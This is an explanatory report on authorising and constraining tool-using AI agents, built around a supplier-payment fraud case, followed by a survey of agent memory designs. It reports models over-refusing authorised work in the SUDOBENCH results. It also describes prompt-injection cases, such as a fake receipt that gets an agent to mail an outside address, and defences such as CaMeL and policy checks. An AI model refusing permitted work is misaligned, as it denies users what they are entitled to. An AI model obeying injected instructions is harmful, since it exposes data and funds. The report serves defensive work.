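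*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of count to 12 invented workflows, by step instead of by day. Granting every permission at the start left an average of 26 unneeded units per workflow, and granting on demand left 13. Permissions that expired after each step left none, but this was certain in advance because the expiry rule was given exactly what each step needed. Under both of the other methods, 13 units came from permissions the agent kept after their last use, which granting on demand does not remove.

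They also ran a small model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated mail task. After it had sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing instructions to send another to an outside address. The model sent the second message in all nine runs where its sending permission persisted, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. This shows that expiry can stop such an attack, but not how often it would, because the test covered only one task and one weak model.

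Short-lived access tokens alone don't end an agent's permission when its task ends. When Thursday's token expires, the agent's software can use its refresh token to get another with the same scopes. The software can request fewer scopes for Friday, but the clerk's approval for exporting remains in force. The firm therefore has to revoke both the token and the approval when the task ends.

AWS's guidance for its cloud customers, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, recommends using credentials that expire automatically and granting extra permissions only when they are needed. At the purchasing firm, the authorization server could apply a policy for each type of task and start every task with the minimum permissions. If the clerk had to approve each task in a browser instead, 100 runs a week would require at least 100 approvals. *Authorization Architectures for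 Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that such schemes should be judged by the requests they wrongly refuse, the delays they cause and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

An attack can also trigger a request for more scopes. If Halden's covering note leads the model to try to change bank details, the server refuses and the clerk is asked to approve suppliers:write, which looks reasonable for an agent that edits supplier records. No clerk is available overnight, so the firm should set unattended runs to give up when they lack a scope, which MCP allows for software that acts on its own behalf.

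### What a scope cannot say

The scope `payments:draft` lets the agent draft a payment to any supplier, for any amount, for any reason. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between an operator, such as "transfer", and an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". Narrower scopes don't close the gap. With 400 suppliers and 20 bands of amounts, the payment system would need 8,000 scopes, and none would specify which invoice the payment was for.

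*OAuthHub* (2026) reports that Canvas, a learning platform, requests full access to Google Drive but reads only the files students choose for their assignments. This suggests that Google's scopes are too coarse.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, puts the missing detail into a structured field. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give a bank transfer as their main example. Adapted to Halden's invoice, the request might look like this:

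```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_draft",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "8400.00"},
  "creditorName": "Halden Packaging",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "(account number)"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 2207"
}]
```

The authorization server shows these details to the clerk and attaches the approved version to the token. The payment system then has to compare every draft with the approved details, so the agent cannot change the amount or pay someone else.

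The same field could let the agent correct a phone number without touching a bank account, which suppliers:write cannot do:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {"type": "supplier_record", "actions": ["read"],
   "datatypes": ["contacts", "bank_details"]},
  {"type": "supplier_record", "actions": ["write"],
   "datatypes": ["contacts"]}
]
```

The two entries need to be separate because every action in an entry applies to every type of data in that entry. A single entry listing both actions and both types would let the agent change bank details.

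All this works only if the vendor has defined a type such as "supplier_record" and its software enforces it. The standard also has no general way to determine whether one request would permit more than another. With scopes, the firm can easily require that no token exchange adds a permission. With detailed requests, the authorization server needs separate rules for each type, such as a rule that approval for €10,000 covers a payment of €8,400.

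*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), an August draft, extends the idea to refusals. A payment system that rejects a call can return the exact details the agent's software must get approved, such as a payment of €100 to a particular account. *Policy and Lifecycle Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposed tying an approval's lifetime to the task's, but that draft was valid only until 8 August.

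In the Halden case, a detailed request might not have prevented the loss. The agent took the new account number from the fraudulent note, so the approval page would have shown the right supplier, the right amount and the fraudster's account. To catch the fraud, the clerk would have had to compare the number with an independent record. Sharma and colleagues object that approving every payment's details amounts to confirming every step, which people soon do without looking. They would instead derive the permitted operations from the user's task.

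### Access inherited from the user

Even a well-chosen scope can expose too much when the agent acts for a person. With a files:read token in the clerk's name, the agent can open every file the clerk can. That may include a salary list that someone shared with the whole company years ago and forgot. An agent that searches all 12 applications for "Halden" and "payment terms" might find the list, even though the clerk never has.

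Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365 permissions, surveyed 327 IT and security managers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 43% of the organisations surveyed had thoroughly reviewed permissions and over-sharing before deploying AI tools. An agent could inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it in 9% of organisations, and 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access.

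The survey also found that 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". The headline figure, that 90% had experienced or suspected an incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access, is less informative because only 39% had confirmed one and the question wasn't limited to AI. Syskit benefits from alarming results, and the managers' answers are self-reported. Still, 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, while only 4% could produce a full access report within an hour. Slow reporting suggests that many had not checked recently, though it doesn't prove they were wrong.

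The purchasing firm can limit the agent to files that both the clerk and the agent have permission to open:

```
files the agent can open = files the clerk can open
                           ∩ files the firm allows the agent to open
```

If the agent's own permission list contains only the contract folder, the agent cannot reach the forgotten salary list. Some products cannot enforce such a list and give the agent all of the user's access. In that case, the firm first has to remove any access the clerk doesn't need. A quick way to gauge the problem would be to sign in as the clerk and search for "salary", "password" and "confidential".

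## Checking each action against the task

A valid token for `payments:draft` lets an agent draft a payment to a fraudster as well as one to Halden Packaging. To tell them apart, software has to check the account number, amount and invoice in each call against what the firm owes.

Popular tools for building agents leave it to the developer to check each action. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none of them checks the values in each call before running it. In one test, LangChain carried out an unauthorised payout, while a separate check called ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate checks the scope, the authority for the payment, whether the amount is within a limit and whether the payment is a repeat,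 and it refuses anything that no rule allows. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test, but with so few calls the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

### One payment through a policy check

A policy check is ordinary software between the agent and a tool that allows or refuses each proposed call. The model takes no part in the decision. Suppose the agent has read the fraudulent covering note and proposes paying the new account. With a rule invented for this example, the check might work like this:

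```
Rule      allow draft_payment when
            account = verified_account(supplier)
            and amount ≤ open_order(supplier, invoice)
            and invoice is unpaid
          otherwise hold for finance

Call      draft_payment(supplier: "Halden Packaging",
                        account:  (number from the covering note),
                        amount:   8400.00,
                        invoice:  "2207")

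Result    account: no match
          amount:  within the order
          invoice: unpaid

Decision  hold for finance
```

If the call had contained the account Halden has used for years, all three conditions would have held and the payment system would have received the draft.

As with the list of permitted mail addresses, finance has to keep the verified accounts where the agent cannot edit them. Otherwise the agent could change Halden's record and then draft a payment that matches it.

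Every route to the payment system also has to pass through the check. If the agent has a web browser and a login to the payment vendor's site, it can fill in the payment form there and bypass the check.

The policy enforcement point is the component that allows or blocks a call, and the policy decision point is the one that evaluates the rule. They can be separate products. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines a standard interface between them, which NIST expects to help companies apply detailed rules on a larger scale. The firm could then keep its rules in one place instead of writing them into 12 connectors.

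### Rules written in advance

Finance could write rules like this by hand, once, to cover every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a language for writing them. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as an amount below a limit or a recipient on a list. The check applies the forbidding rules before the allowing ones and refuses any call that matches no rule. It can also return the reason for a refusal, so the agent can try something else.

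Hand-written rules suit prohibitions that never change, such as a ban on deleting suppliers. They are harder to write for payees, because the right payee depends on the invoice. Progent therefore adds another layer, in which a language model writes rules for the current task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A hidden instruction in an email could influence those proposals, so a solver compares the old rules with the new ones:

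```
apply the change automatically    if A(new) ⊆ A(old)
ask for approval                  otherwise

where A(...) is the set of all calls that the rules allow
```

Suppose the rules allow payments to any supplier on finance's list. When the agent opens Halden's invoice, a change that allows payments only to Halden takes effect immediately. A change that lets the agent edit bank details needs approval, because it allows calls that the old rules refused. The task layer cannot override a prohibition in the firm's fixed rules.

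*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes writing rules by hand, and that model-written changes rely on the model to filter out hostile text. The solver removes much of that reliance, but only if whoever approves the wider rules can recognise a bad one.

### Rules drawn from the request

Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), generates the policy before the agent starts work. It gives a language model the user's request and context that the developer trusts, such as the user's address list and folder names. The model writes the rules and a reason for each, and ordinary code enforces them. For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca let the agent send mail only from the user, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. It also banned deletion.

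The written reasons help a reviewer, but generated rules still need testing. The published rule for recipients matches "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so it would also accept eve@work.com.example.net.

On 20 office tasks, a simple agent completed an average of 14.0 without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to do what urgent emails asked. The purchasing agent is usually in the same situation, because its job is to act on what suppliers write.

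CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), also fixes its limits before an agent reads anything untrusted, but it divides the permissions among several agents. A model uses the request and the project's file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions, and each agent gets only the permissions its job requires. An agent that runs tests cannot edit code, so an instruction hidden in the test output cannot make it plant a backdoor. Another agent can still edit that code to make the repair.

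The purchasing firm could similarly divide the work between two agents. One would read supplier mail and fill in a form with fixed fields, and the other would prepare payments from the forms. The mail-reading agent would have no access to the payment system, but it could still copy a fraudster's account number into the form.

In PAuth, the design in *Beyond OAuth*, the service that receives a call does the checking. The user signs the text of the task, and every service involved gets a copy. Each service then has its own language model translate the task into code, from which it derives the exact call to expect. Sharma and colleagues give the example of paying a quarter of a credit-card balance from a bank account. The bank would expect this:

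```
transfer(user's bank account, card account, card balance / 4)
```

The card company signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $1,200, the bank computes a payment of $300 and asks the user before accepting any other amount or payee.

This works well when the request is specific. "Deal with the new invoices" includes no payee or amount, so the payment system would ask the clerk about every draft. The agent could read the invoices first, rewrite the request as "pay €8,400 to this account for invoice 2207", and give it to the clerk to sign with the new details highlighted. But the account number would come from the covering note, which is the same weakness that a detailed OAuth request has.

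### Following untrusted data

A hidden sentence can do harm by adding a step to the agent's work or by changing a value in a planned step. Google DeepMind's CaMeL defends against each separately. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and then proposes an extension.

One model receives the clerk's request but never the mail. It writes a short program, which might read the new messages, extract the supplier, amount and account from each invoice, and draft a payment. A second model, which has no tools, extracts these details. If Halden's note contains a hidden instruction to email the price list to a competitor, it cannot add that step because the program is already written.

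The note can still supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy at every tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule for payments, which in words is:

```
whenever the program calls send_money,
neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data
```

At the purchasing firm, this rule would stop every payment based on an emailed invoice, even when the invoice is genuine. A workable version would take the account from finance's list and accept the amount on the invoice if it matches an order.

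CaMeLoT checks a program before any tool runs. If the program could break a rule at a later step, the model receives a description of the failing path and can try to repair the program. This check is useful for rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent changes bank details.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, labels data as trusted or untrusted while the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a basic agent that can no longer take consequential actions once untrusted text enters its context. This is almost exactly the rule from Willison and Bista's exchange. Under that rule, the basic agent's success on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

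FIDES avoids some of this loss by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. The model sees a name that stands for the text and can pass the text to a tool without reading it. When it needs to know something about the text, a separate model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which cannot carry a hidden instruction. A rule can then require a message's recipient to come from a trusted context while allowing untrusted text in the body.

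With its rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, and none of the benchmark's attacks truly succeeded. The unprotected basic agent allowed 152 attacks. FIDES allowed 21 with its rules switched off, so hiding the text was not enough to stop every attack.

Labels can also be wrong. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that FIDES-style tracking raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where untrusted data had not influenced the action. The tracking also missed 23 of 40 cases where the data had influenced the agent's choice of action without being copied into it.

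Labels can disappear when one agent calls another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database. The coordinating agent then asked a third agent to post a summary of them on Slack, and its request included an instruction hidden in the database. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the details to an outside address. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool.

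### Attacks stopped and work lost

The following results come from different tests, so a lower attack rate in one row does not make that system safer than another.

| System | Successful attacks, without and with it | Useful work, without and with it | What the firm must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same | The fixed rules, and whoever approves wider ones |
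| CapScope | 47 and 3 of 75 runs | 72 and 68 of 75 repairs | The predicted ceiling and the code that enforces it |
| PAuth | With it, none of 634 altered calls passed unasked | With it, 71 of 100 original tasks ran without a question, and all 100 once reworded | Each service's translation of the task, its own data, and the user's reading of the task |
| CaMeL on each agent | 12.9% and 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points lower with it, on a separate benchmark | The request, the tool descriptions and the software that runs the program |

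Progent's result is for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every wider rule automatically, to imitate a careless user. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the model's initial rules stayed unchanged, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything hostile. *AGENTCAP* (2026) matched Progent's attack success rate on the same benchmark and completed more of the tasks. It can also forbid combinations of permissions, which would suit a firm that wants to keep private data, untrusted text and outgoing mail apart.

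The most informative comparison in the CapScope test is with a policy tailored to the task but shared by all the agents. Attacks succeeded in 33 of 75 runs under the shared policy, which had to let every agent edit code because one of them needed to. With CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 runs, but the check stopped most of these attempts. The average run took 316 seconds, up from 145 without protection, partly because the model kept retrying refused calls. Bouras and colleagues used one model and five small repair jobs, so a purchasing department might get quite different results.

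PAuth compares each call with an exact expectation, so it should catch an altered payee or amount whenever the translation is right. Real requests are often vague, so the 29 tasks that led to questions are a better guide to how it would work in practice. The design also requires each service to run a language model and receive the text of the task. The purchasing firm cannot impose this on its payment vendor, but it could run the check in its own proxy.

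Two older models account for nearly all the successful attacks in the CaMeL row. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL had little room to improve security for the two newer models, and it reduced their useful work by an average of 13.4 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that strong models are immune, because in a large test, attackers who adapted to a model had some success against every leading model. They also switched off CaMeL's rules about data, so the experiment measured protection against attacks that add steps, but not against attacks that supply a false account number.

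### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

It would be much simpler to put the rules in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works, using 135 pairs of scenarios. The model should carry out a request in one scenario of each pair and refuse the same request in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to forward a client's contact list. The memo is the same in both scenarios, but a header from the agent's software identifies its author as a verified colleague in one and an unverified outsider in the other. Other pairs differ in whether the session's list of scopes includes the action.

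A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so always obeying and always refusing both score zero. Averaged over ten models, the results were:

| What the model receives | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| Neither sources nor scopes | 5.8% |
| Sources, marked as authenticated or not | 20.1% |
| Scopes granted to the session | 45.9% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Both, with code blocking every unauthorised call | 62.9% |

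With no information, the model can't tell the two halves apart, so the 5.8% is chance variation. With both sources and scopes, the models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%. That is a large improvement for two short additions to the prompt, but the remaining 14% would be far too many at a firm that pays invoices. Code can refuse every unauthorised request that it can recognise.

Checking a scope is a simple lookup. It is harder to check whether an outsider's memo prompted a call, because the software has to track which text influenced the model, as CaMeL and FIDES attempt to do. The last row is an upper limit because Siu and colleagues calculated it by assuming a perfect tracker and did not build one.

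The models also failed to carry out 37–39% of the authorised requests, whatever information they had. In 22% of a sample of these failures, the model refused, citing the sensitivity of the material, even though the user had permission. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33–61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused just 32% of unauthorised ones. Code can block a call but cannot make the model propose one, so it cannot fix the failures on authorised requests.

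Some of those failures occurred because the test stopped each run after five turns. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. But anyone who can write into a document can imitate the headers. When Siu and colleagues put false headers or permissions into documents, models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) also compares instructions alone with instructions backed by a check in code. The check sits between the agent and the business system and filters both the agent's calls and the system's answers, so it can remove a secret field from a record before the model reads it. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and the agent's builder can only reduce it. On imitation versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow, protected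 data leaked or a forbidden change went through in 57.6% of trials with instructions alone and 0.2% with the check added.

The agents also did less of what users asked, with the completion rate falling from 79.1% to 60.9%. But some of what they stopped doing was work they should not have done, and the share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by about 20 percentage points. In four answers, the agent reconstructed a protected value it had never received, so filtering out fields doesn't always prevent an agent from inferring them from the remaining data. The researchers work for the data company Redpanda, and their prototype is a simplified version of its production system.

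### Steps that nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed rules is that they also block legitimate steps. Suppose Halden sends a corrected invoice for €8,650 because freight costs have risen. The amount exceeds the order, so the check holds the payment even though the firm owes the money. An agent without the check would have paid the invoice, as a sensible clerk probably would have.

The same problem appeared on a small scale in the experiments. Conseca blocked an agent from creating an empty file for a summary because the task did not strictly require it, and the agent could not find another way. In two of CapScope's seven failed runs, the predicted ceiling left out permission to edit the file that needed repair. Tsai and Bagdasarian consider the problem fundamental to their method. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the rule-writer must read the email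 to write the right rules, which exposes it to whatever else the email contains.

Progent lets the rules grow during the task, with approval. CapScope can ask the user for one extra permission, although Bouras and colleagues switched this off in their test. PAuth asks the user about anything unexpected and never refuses a call outright. FIDES can let untrusted text decide a yes-or-no question, so it can handle some surprises without asking a person. If the possible responses to an invoice are "pay", "query" and "reject", a hostile email can at worst trigger the wrong one.

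These are reasonable answers, but most of them send the difficult cases to a person. The number of such cases depends on the rules. To measure it in advance, the purchasing firm can run the check for a month without letting it block anything, and count the legitimate calls it would have stopped. The rules are probably usable if finance would have received three questions a week, but if it would have received 60, somebody should rewrite them before switching the check on.

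### Asking a person to approve

NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. It compares this to sign-in attacks in which a criminal who has a password sends repeated confirmation requests until the account owner taps "approve". An agent that asks about every step can teach people the same habit without any attacker. The firm then has a record of consent that nobody really gave, which weakens accountability.

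The number of approval requests rises quickly with the length of a task. Among Sharma and colleagues' 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. If the purchasing agent makes five calls for each of 100 invoices a week, approving every call means 500 requests a week. Spending ten seconds on each would take a tedious 83 minutes in total, and ten seconds is too short to verify a bank account.

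NIST argues by analogy and gives no figures for how people respond to agents. Shi and colleagues come closest to measuring this. In their experiment, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposal to widen them. Only 6% of rule changes widened the rules, so the reviewer had few to consider. The experiment shows that careful review can work. It doesn't show how often clerks would review carefully, because someone reviewing rules in a security experiment has reason to look for attacks, while a clerk at the end of the month wants to get the invoices paid.

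The firm should therefore require approval only for calls that are rare, hard to reverse and possible for a person to verify. A change of bank details and the first payment to a new supplier meet all three conditions. Reading an invoice or moving a message to a folder does not need approval. Neither does a payment that matches a verified account and an open order, since a person in finance already releases the money.

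Approvers need the facts that would reveal a fraud. For Halden's new account, the request might look like this:

```
Supplier     Halden Packaging
Change       bank account ending 3021 → ending 7745
Came from    a covering note received today from outside the firm
Affects      invoice 2207 (€8,400) and all later payments
Before you   call Halden on the number in finance's own list
approve
```

The policy check should assemble this request from the proposed tool call and the firm's records. A summary by the agent might repeat the fraudster's explanation for the change, and a clerk who called the phone number in the email would reach the fraudster. Even the number in the supplier database is unsafe if the agent can edit contacts.

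Millstone and colleagues add that the request should reach the approver through a channel the agent cannot read or forge, and that the approval should cover only the exact call on hold. If the agent later changes the amount, it needs a new approval. It also needs one if the firm reduces the agent's authority while the call is waiting. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a check that rejects such outdated approvals just before the action takes effect.

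Requests from the agent can also be dangerous. MCP lets a server ask the user for information during a task, and NIST points out that the server could ask for a password. Clerks should know that a genuine approval never requires a password.

NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person approves a sequence of actions before the agent starts. One plan could replace dozens of separate requests, much as signing the task does in PAuth. For the purchasing agent, the plan might cover reading the mail, matching invoices to orders and drafting payments to verified accounts. Paying a new bank account would fall outside the plan, so the agent would leave Halden's invoice for the morning and move to the next one.

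## Choosing how the agent stores what it remembers

When the purchasing agent leaves Halden's invoice until morning, the next run starts with a fresh context. The invoice is still in the mailbox, but the reason for the delay is lost unless the agent's software saved it in persistent memory, which holds notes that carry over between sessions. The design of that memory affects whether the morning run gets a correct note, an outdated one or none.

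### Writing and retrieving

Memory systems differ a great deal inside, but Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe five of them with the same two operations. In slightly simplified notation:

```
after session t         M(t)    = U(M(t−1), trajectory(t))
before session t+1      context = r(M(t), request(t+1))
```

M is the stored memory, and the trajectory is the record of a session, including the request, the tool calls, their results and the reply. U updates M, and r selects the part of M that goes into the next context. r can never retrieve something that U left out, but if r misses something that U stored, it may still retrieve it for a later request.

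Many systems select stored items by their similarity to the request. An embedding model converts each item into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software converts the request the same way and scores each item by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the request's. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

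Suppose another supplier, Lindqvist Labels, really did change banks in June, and finance confirmed the new account by phone. In August the clerk writes, "Pay the Lindqvist Labels invoice to its bank account." The memory contains three items about this supplier, with invented scores:

| Stored item | Age | Similarity | Passes a cut-off of 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Lindqvist Labels invoices to the bank account ending 1188 | 14 months | 0.86 | Yes |
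| Lindqvist Labels sends its invoices on the first Monday of the month | 12 months | 0.78 | Yes |
| Lindqvist has moved to a new bank, finance confirmed 6402 by phone | 2 months | 0.71 | No |

The model receives the old account number but not the new one. The old note scores highest because its wording nearly repeats the request, and the score does not reflect which note is still true. With a cut-off of 0.70, the model would receive both numbers and have to choose between them.

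The firm could lower the scores of older notes. If a score halves with each year of a note's age, the three scores become 0.38, 0.39 and 0.63, and the new account comes first. But the same rule would favour the note about Halden's false account, which is newer than the note about the true one. The agent should look up account numbers in finance's list every time and never store them in memory.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measured how often outdated facts mislead agents. The agents had to act on a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund, and in the hardest tasks that fact had since changed. Depending on the domain, GPT-4.1-mini completed 35–70% of these tasks with similarity search, 75–100% with a store that overwrites old facts, and 95–100% with the full history. Adding similarity search to the overwriting store gave worse results than the store alone,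 because the search brought back the old values.

The agent also often failed to use the right fact after finding it. In 55 of the hardest tasks, the search returned the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, an old model, but a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

### Six designs

Many products combine several of these designs.

| Design | What the software stores | Who decides what to keep | How the agent finds it | Can a person read and correct it? |
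|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text files | Notes in ordinary files | The model, as it works | It opens or searches the files | Yes, in any text editor |
| Searchable log | Every message and tool result | Nobody needs to | Search by words or patterns | Easy to read, but very long, and a correction is one more entry |
| Extracted facts | Short statements, each with a vector | A model that reads the session | Similarity to the request | Yes, one fact at a time |
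| Dated knowledge graph | Links between people, firms and things, with dates | A model that reads the session | Search for links, then follow them | With a suitable tool |
| Learned procedures | Steps or strategies from past tasks | A model that reviews past tasks | Similarity to the new task | Readable, but hard to check without trying them |
| Compaction summary | A summary in place of earlier text | The model, when the context is nearly full | It is always in the context | Rarely in time, because the task continues at once |

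Two systems from 2023 influenced many later ones. Generative Agents, which simulated human behaviour, stored each character's experiences and retrieved them by recency, importance and relevance. MemGPT gave the model tools for moving text between its context and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. *MemMachine* (2026) points out that this approach depends on the model's own decisions and can slow the agent down.

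Text files are the simplest design. The purchasing agent might keep a file containing the line "Invoice 2207 on hold, finance is checking the account", and the clerk could delete the line once finance had finished. The weakness of this design is that it depends on the model to write the line.

A log avoids that problem by keeping everything. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes a simple one called GrepMem, which appends every message and tool result to a text file. When the context fills up, the model writes a summary and continues from that and the original task, but it can still search the file. The search only matches characters, so a search for "bank account" misses a message that only says "IBAN".

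Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with each of several memory designs and fed it streams of records up to 968,000 tokens long, about 30 times what its context could hold. The model answered 95–97% of later questions when it used GrepMem, but at most 21% when it used summaries alone or a method that hides old tool results. The questions were about exact values and counts, which suit GrepMem's text search unusually well. GrepMem's lead over summaries was only 8.8 percentage points on research tasks where the model had the questions from the start.

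Extracted facts take up much less space than full conversations. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) tested Mem0, an open-source system that stores extracted facts. A cheap model read each conversation in batches and wrote down short facts, an embedding model converted each fact into 1,536 numbers, and the system retrieved the 20 facts most similar to each question. This compressed conversations of about 101,600 tokens roughly 35 to 1, but lost some details that mattered. For example, the system still answered that one user took two yoga classes a week after the user had gone up to three.

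A dated graph is meant to handle such changes. Zep, a commercial example, stores facts as links and records when each was valid. Lindqvist Labels would have a link to account 1188 that ended in June and another to account 6402 that began then. This works if the model building the graph detects that the second fact replaces the first.

A graph may also have no way to store a fact that someone needs later. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the stored memory contained the answers to 60 questions about agents' past work. HippoRAG, a graph of entities and their relations, contained 10% of the answers, partly because it had dropped the order of the agent's steps. PlugMem contained 98% because it also keeps the raw record. But in the full test, it answered no more than 25% of the questions correctly in any of the three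 groups, because its search usually failed to retrieve what it had stored.

Learned procedures record how to do a task. After processing a few dozen invoices, the purchasing agent might save, "If an invoice has no order number, search by amount and date." In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) compared four systems that learn procedures with a simpler method that retrieves the records of similar past tasks. Learned procedures could do better on web tasks, but several did worse on tasks that used other software tools. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent may repeat a procedure from one successful task where it no longer fits. For example, searching by amount and date may not identify the right order if two suppliers send invoices for €8,400 in the same week.

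### Memory in current products

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes how ChatGPT's memory has moved from a list of facts towards a summary that a background process keeps rewriting. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved individual memories during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that", and many of them became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a process that writes memories from past chats without the user asking. The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went.

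In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The 2026 long-term accuracy figure still leaves an error rate of about one in four, which may be tolerable for restaurant recommendations but would be far too high for payment terms.

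Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list under an answer may show which chat, file or email the answer drew on. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary leaves out some details and the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. An auditor therefore can't rely on either as a full record. The memory can also use connected apps such as Gmail, so text written by outsiders could enter it. Administrators can manage memory for a whole workspace, and in ChatGPT Enterprise with Regulated Workspace the newer version of memory is off until an administrator makes it available.

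Claude can search a user's earlier chats, and it also saves context for new conversations and for tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work (Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). Memory is on by default in the Free, Pro and Max plans. Claude does not store certain details, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status (Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). Users can edit, pause or reset the memory, and each project has a separate one (Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*). Separate projects would let the firm keep what Claude learns about suppliers out of work on staff appraisals.

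A company that builds its own agent can choose a more open arrangement. Anthropic's developer platform has a memory tool that uses plain text files and was in beta in late 2025. Claude checks a directory called /memories before it starts a task and proposes changes through tool calls. The company's software carries out those calls and stores the files wherever the company likes. Anthropic advises restricting every operation to that directory, because a call with a path outside it could read or overwrite the company's other files. If the purchasing firm put the directory under version control, a clerk could review each day's changes line by line.

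### Whether elaborate memory is worth its cost

The alternative to a memory store is to give the model the whole history every time. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared this approach with Mem0, using GPT-5-mini. On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about chat histories of around 100,000 tokens each, the model answered 82.4% of the questions correctly with the full history and 49.0% with Mem0. On LoCoMo, which has ten shorter conversations, it answered 92.9% correctly with the full history and 57.7% with Mem0. On a third test, about users' stable preferences, the gap was only 7 points.

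Mem0 was cheaper in total than using the full history from the tenth question on. Extracting the facts cost about 4.4 cents per history, and each question then cost 0.13 cents. With the full history, the first question cost 2.65 cents and later ones about 0.36, because providers charge much less for text they have processed recently. Without that discount, every question would cost 2.65 cents and Mem0 would be cheaper from the second question on. This may well apply to an agent that runs once a night, because the discount depends on asking again soon.

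Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, added a third option, in which a coding agent searches the raw history with ordinary file tools. All methods answered 152 questions about one LoCoMo conversation. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers | Cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Pi, a coding agent, searching the raw file | 99% | $6.95 |
| Full history | 95% | $17.84 |
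| Mem0 | 95% | about $37 |
| Keyword search | 90% | about $2 |
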